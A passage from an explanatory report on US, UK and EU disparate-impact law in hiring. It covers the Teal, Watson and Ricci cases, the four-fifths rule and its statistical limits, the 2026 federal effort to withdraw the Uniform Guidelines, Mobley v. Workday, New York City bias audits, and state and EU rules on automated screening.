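| Promoted, as a share of all who took the test | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

Connecticut argued that the final result, or "bottom line", favoured Black candidates, so nobody could challenge the test. The Supreme Court rejected this by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete. A Black candidate who failed an unjustified test gained nothing from the promotion of another Black candidate. The case went back to the lower courts, where Connecticut could still try to show that the test was job-related.

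The four dissenters argued that because a disparate-impact claim relies on figures for a group, an employer should be able to answer it with figures for the same group. They also feared that employers would drop tests or turn to quotas. Their first point has some merit, because a statistical disparity can't identify which of the people who failed would have passed a better test. But the test had already eliminated the four employees, so the second stage could not help them.

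The rule in Teal resembles what computer scientists call local fairness, since a court can examine every stage. But it is weaker than the requirement Emelianov and colleagues studied, because it lets employers keep unequal pass rates that they can justify. The loss of accuracy in their study is therefore not an estimate of the loss under Teal.

The test in Teal eliminated everyone who failed it. If an employer instead adds test and interview scores together, a low test score alone does not eliminate anyone, and it is less clear whether a worker should challenge the test, its weight or the composite score.

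### Watson and subjective interviews

After Griggs and Teal, an employer might have thought it safer to rely on interviews. Clara Watson, a Black employee of Fort Worth Bank & Trust in Texas, applied for four promotions, and the bank gave all four to white colleagues. The bank, which had about 80 employees, had no formal criteria for promotion, so supervisors used their own judgement.

In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that workers can bring disparate-impact claims against subjective practices as well as objective ones. Otherwise, it reasoned, Duke Power could have escaped liability by adding a brief interview to its tests and treating neither as decisive, because the combined process would have counted as subjective. The Court did not decide whether the bank had discriminated.

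Lawyers made use of the ruling. *Statement of Kathleen K. Lundquist* (2007), testimony to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, reported that recent class actions had attacked "excessive subjectivity" in unstructured interviews and performance reviews. Lundquist's company develops employment tests, so she had a stake in how interviews compare with tests. But unstructured interviews have an average validity of only 0.19, which would make them hard to defend if they produced a large disparity.

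That disparity is often the harder part to prove. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, because thousands of managers had made the decisions at their own discretion and the women had not identified a common practice behind them. A scoring program used in every store might have been such a practice.

### Ricci and the discarded exams

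In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The written part counted for 60% and the oral part for 40%, as the city's contract with the union required. Under the city's rules, ten candidates were eligible for the vacant lieutenant posts, all of them white, and nine were eligible for the captain posts, seven white and two Hispanic. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed then sued.

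In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters who sued New Haven. It held that discarding exam results because of their racial pattern was disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. Besides unequal pass rates, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The majority found no strong evidence of either.

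The Court also considered the weights. Counting the oral part for 70% would have allowed the city to consider two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. But the majority saw no evidence that the 60/40 weighting was arbitrary, and said changing it after seeing the scores could have violated the 1991 ban on adjusting scores by race. It objected to adding score bands then for the same reason. The ruling gives legal support to the earlier advice to fix Pareto-optimal weights before anyone takes the test.

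Ricci did not settle whether the original weights were lawful. In 2011 a federal appeals court allowed Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, to challenge them in a disparate-impact claim. He said he had the best oral score of the 77 candidates for lieutenant but ranked 24th overall because of his written score.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which describe how to check a screen for adverse impact and justify its use. The guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule, under which the agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact.

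A difference smaller than the rule's threshold can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged applicants from a particular group. The second exception could cover an interview format that makes more women than men drop out. A difference larger than the threshold may not count if the numbers are small and chance could explain it.

Small numbers are a serious problem for the rule. The agencies' own example has 20 men and 10 women applying for four jobs. If the employer hires three men and one woman, the rates are 15% and 10%, and the ratio is 0.67. If it hires one more woman and one fewer man, women's rate is twice men's. The written test in Teal and the exams in Ricci show the same difficulty with real candidates:

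| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Impact ratio | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut supervisors (Teal) | 206 of 259 | 26 of 48 | 0.68 | under 0.1% |
| New Haven lieutenants (Ricci) | 25 of 43 | 6 of 19 | 0.54 | about 10% |
| New Haven captains (Ricci) | 16 of 25 | 3 of 8 | 0.59 | about 24% |

The New Haven ratios look worse, but the Connecticut evidence is much stronger. The four-fifths rule can be too lenient when the numbers are large. If 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women pass a test, the ratio is 0.84, which passes the rule, yet chance could not plausibly explain a shortfall of 800 women. Courts therefore treat the four-fifths threshold as a rule of thumb and usually look at statistical significance as well.

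Under the Guidelines, an employer first checks whether the whole hiring process has an adverse impact. If it does, the employer should then examine each component. If it does not, the agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine the components, except when one helps to continue the effects of past discrimination or when courts have generally found that kind of screen not to be job-related.

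This policy concerns which cases the agencies pursue. Since Teal, an employer can't use it as a defence against an applicant who failed an unjustified test. Checking the whole process first still catches cases that a check of each step would miss. For example, two uncorrelated screens that each have a ratio of 0.82 have a combined ratio of 0.67. A worker suing over that process would normally still have to identify the screen responsible. She could try to show that one screen's disparity is statistically significant even though its ratio is above 0.80.

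### Validation under the Guidelines

If a screen has adverse impact, the employer must justify using it. The employer can show that the content of the test matches the content of the job, as a typing test does for a typist, or that scores correlate with job performance. Lundquist describes both methods and says employers should keep checking a test after it is in use, because jobs change.

For the second method, the Guidelines normally require a statistically significant correlation. Small employers will often fail to find one even if their test works. The uncorrected correlation behind the average validity of 0.31 is about 0.24, and a company that measured it among 50 employees would get a significant result only about 39% of the time. It would need about 135 employees to raise that to 80%. However, the Guidelines also allow employers to rely on studies of similar jobs elsewhere or carry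 out a study together.

### The attempt to withdraw the Guidelines

The federal government has turned against this framework. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and that September the EEOC instructed its staff to close charges based only on disparate impact. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. The department said the guidelines made employers liable for unequal outcomes whether or not intentional discrimination was likely, and so pressed employers to discriminate by race.

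The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) treats aptitude tests as "presumptively job-related". An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. According to the law firm Felhaber's summary, *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional*, workers would have to show from the start of a case that a specific practice caused the disparity. They would also have to identify an alternative that is equally effective, including in cost and administrative burden.

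According to Felhaber, the Office of Legal Counsel also called the validation requirements "incomprehensible" to typical employers. The figures for a company with 50 employees give that complaint some support. But a presumption in favour of all aptitude tests would protect poorly chosen tests as well as good ones, and it goes much further than the evidence because the tests' validity varies widely between settings.

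Former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal to the opinion on 1 July, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarises in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, and that the opinion relies on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in Ricci while ignoring how the majority reconciled the two kinds of claim. They also think the opinion would let employers use AI tools without checking them against the job's requirements. One of them, former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the old question of whether a screen measures what the job requires applies equally to machine scoring of résumés.

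The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has already removed references to the Guidelines from its federal hiring rules, though it kept the requirement that selection be job-related. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive part of the Guidelines, including the validation framework, through a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. To end the record-keeping duties, the agency must issue a separate proposal and take public comment.

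Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, where it remained in October 2026. It is unclear whether the agency then kept to its timetable. The planned dates have no legal force, so an employer should look for a published final rule before assuming the Guidelines have been rescinded.

### What survives in the statute and in private suits

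Withdrawing the Guidelines would not repeal the three steps, which are in Title VII itself. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts, and applicants can still sue. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, called the opinion a significant shift in the government's position but not a change in the statute or regulations.

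Employers could even be worse off without the Guidelines, which, National Law Review points out, gave them an accepted method of proving that a screen was job-related. They would still have to prove that their screens were job-related, but with less certainty about what evidence a court will accept. Courts may still treat the same principles as persuasive.

Applicants would lose more if the record-keeping duties ended. A rejected applicant knows her own result but not the pass rates at each stage, which she needs under Teal. DirectEmployers (2026) reported that the White House had approved an extension of the record-keeping requirements to June 2029, although National Law Review mentions an unnamed approval from the same month that the government corrected within days. In any case, the record-keeping change is still only a proposal. Employers that stopped keeping such records would be unable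 to say who had been excluded, as happened at the Barcelona employment agency.

The EEOC also voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose that it stop collecting annual reports on the make-up of companies' workforces, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). The agency has used the reports, which cover more than 50 million employees, to decide where to investigate. They count employees by sex, race and job category. They can suggest that a company hires few Black managers, but because they leave out applicants, they can't show whether a test, an interview or a lack of applications is the reason.

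### Mobley v. Workday

In the best-known American case about automated screening, the defendant is a software vendor rather than an employer. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

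In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco let the disparate-impact claims against Workday proceed but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed over to it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed an age claim to proceed as a collective action, so that people over 40 could be notified of the case and join it. That decision did not establish that anyone had suffered discrimination.

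In June 2026, Judge Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims added later to the case, Reuters reported in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026). She ruled that applicants outside California can rely on the state's discrimination law because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure to add it. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools consider only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

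More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says it offers three different features, two that compare an application with a job and one that finds past applicants. It argues that a court would have to examine each job separately because customers switch on and configure these features and their own recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined.

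The argument about configuration is serious because the same tool could have an impact ratio of 0.60 at an employer that reads only the top of the ranking and close to 1 at an employer that reads every application. Combining their results could hide the disparity at the first employer or wrongly implicate the second. The claim that recruiters make the decisions is weaker if they never open the applications at the bottom of the list, because the ranking then works as a cut-off.

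Workday also notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. That comparison proves little because people join such a case after employers reject or ignore them, so their outcomes would look alike whether or not the software was biased. A useful comparison would need the success rates of all applicants at both kinds of employer. The data from the employers do not include applicants' ages, according to Workday, and the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation.

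Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She has not decided whether the software had a disparate impact, whether it caused any particular rejection or whether Workday is liable.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using a covered automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results, including impact ratios. They must also tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

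If a tool selects people, the auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If it produces a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can differ greatly from the share the employer selects. Suppose two equally large groups have average scores 0.23 standard deviations apart. About 55% of one group and 45% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.83. If the employer interviews only the top scorers, and 10% of the higher-scoring group get an interview, about 6.5% of the other group do, a ratio of 0.65.

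An audit of one tool also does not cover the human interview that follows, or applicants who dropped out before the tool scored them. If an ordinary aptitude test has already removed most of one group, the few who remain may do well on the audited tool. Auditors can combine data from several employers, whose applicants may differ from those of the company that posts the result. They do not have to examine age or disability, or whether the scores predict job performance.

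The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help an applicant suing under Title VII. The employer can also conclude that the law does not apply, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, a score that is one factor among several, and weighs no more than the others, may not be covered.

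Enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors looking at the same companies found at least 17 possible cases.

### California and Colorado

California applies its existing discrimination law to automated screens. Regulations in force since October 2025 cover any computer process that makes or helps make an employment decision, including games, tests and software that analyses recorded interviews. Employers must keep the data for four years. A court can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias and what it did about the results. Under the rules, a tool that measures reaction time may discriminate against disabled applicants, so an employer may have to offer them an alternative.

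From January 2027, separate California privacy rules will require covered businesses to tell applicants about automated decision-making and, in some cases, let them opt out.

In 2024 Colorado passed a broader AI law that required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including hiring. Employers would have had to assess the effects of any AI system they used for these decisions, notify applicants and offer those it rejected an appeal, with human review where feasible. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and kept debating changes, so the 2024 text may be out of date and is worth checking against the current statute.

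### Europe

The EU's AI Act classifies most AI systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Developers of such a system must manage its risks, check training data for possible bias, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. Employers must tell applicants that the system is in use, keep its logs and assign a competent person to oversee it. Applicants can ask for an explanation of a decision that relied on the system and significantly affected them.

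These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU has reportedly postponed the duties for hiring systems to December 2027. A ban on using AI to infer emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2025, and the Commission interprets it as covering recruitment.

The Act regulates each AI system and has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, either for a single screen or for the whole process. It also does not cover a numerical test that ordinary software marks with a fixed key, even though such a test may have a larger gap between groups than the recorded interview that follows it.

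European discrimination law fills much of that gap. It applies to any "provision, criterion or practice" that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, whether or not a computer is involved, unless the employer can justify it. British law has the same rule. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a test that civil servants had to pass to compete for promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody could explain why. The Court held that the candidates did not have to explain the difference. They only had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had themselves been disadvantaged by failing it. The Home Office could then try to justify using the test.
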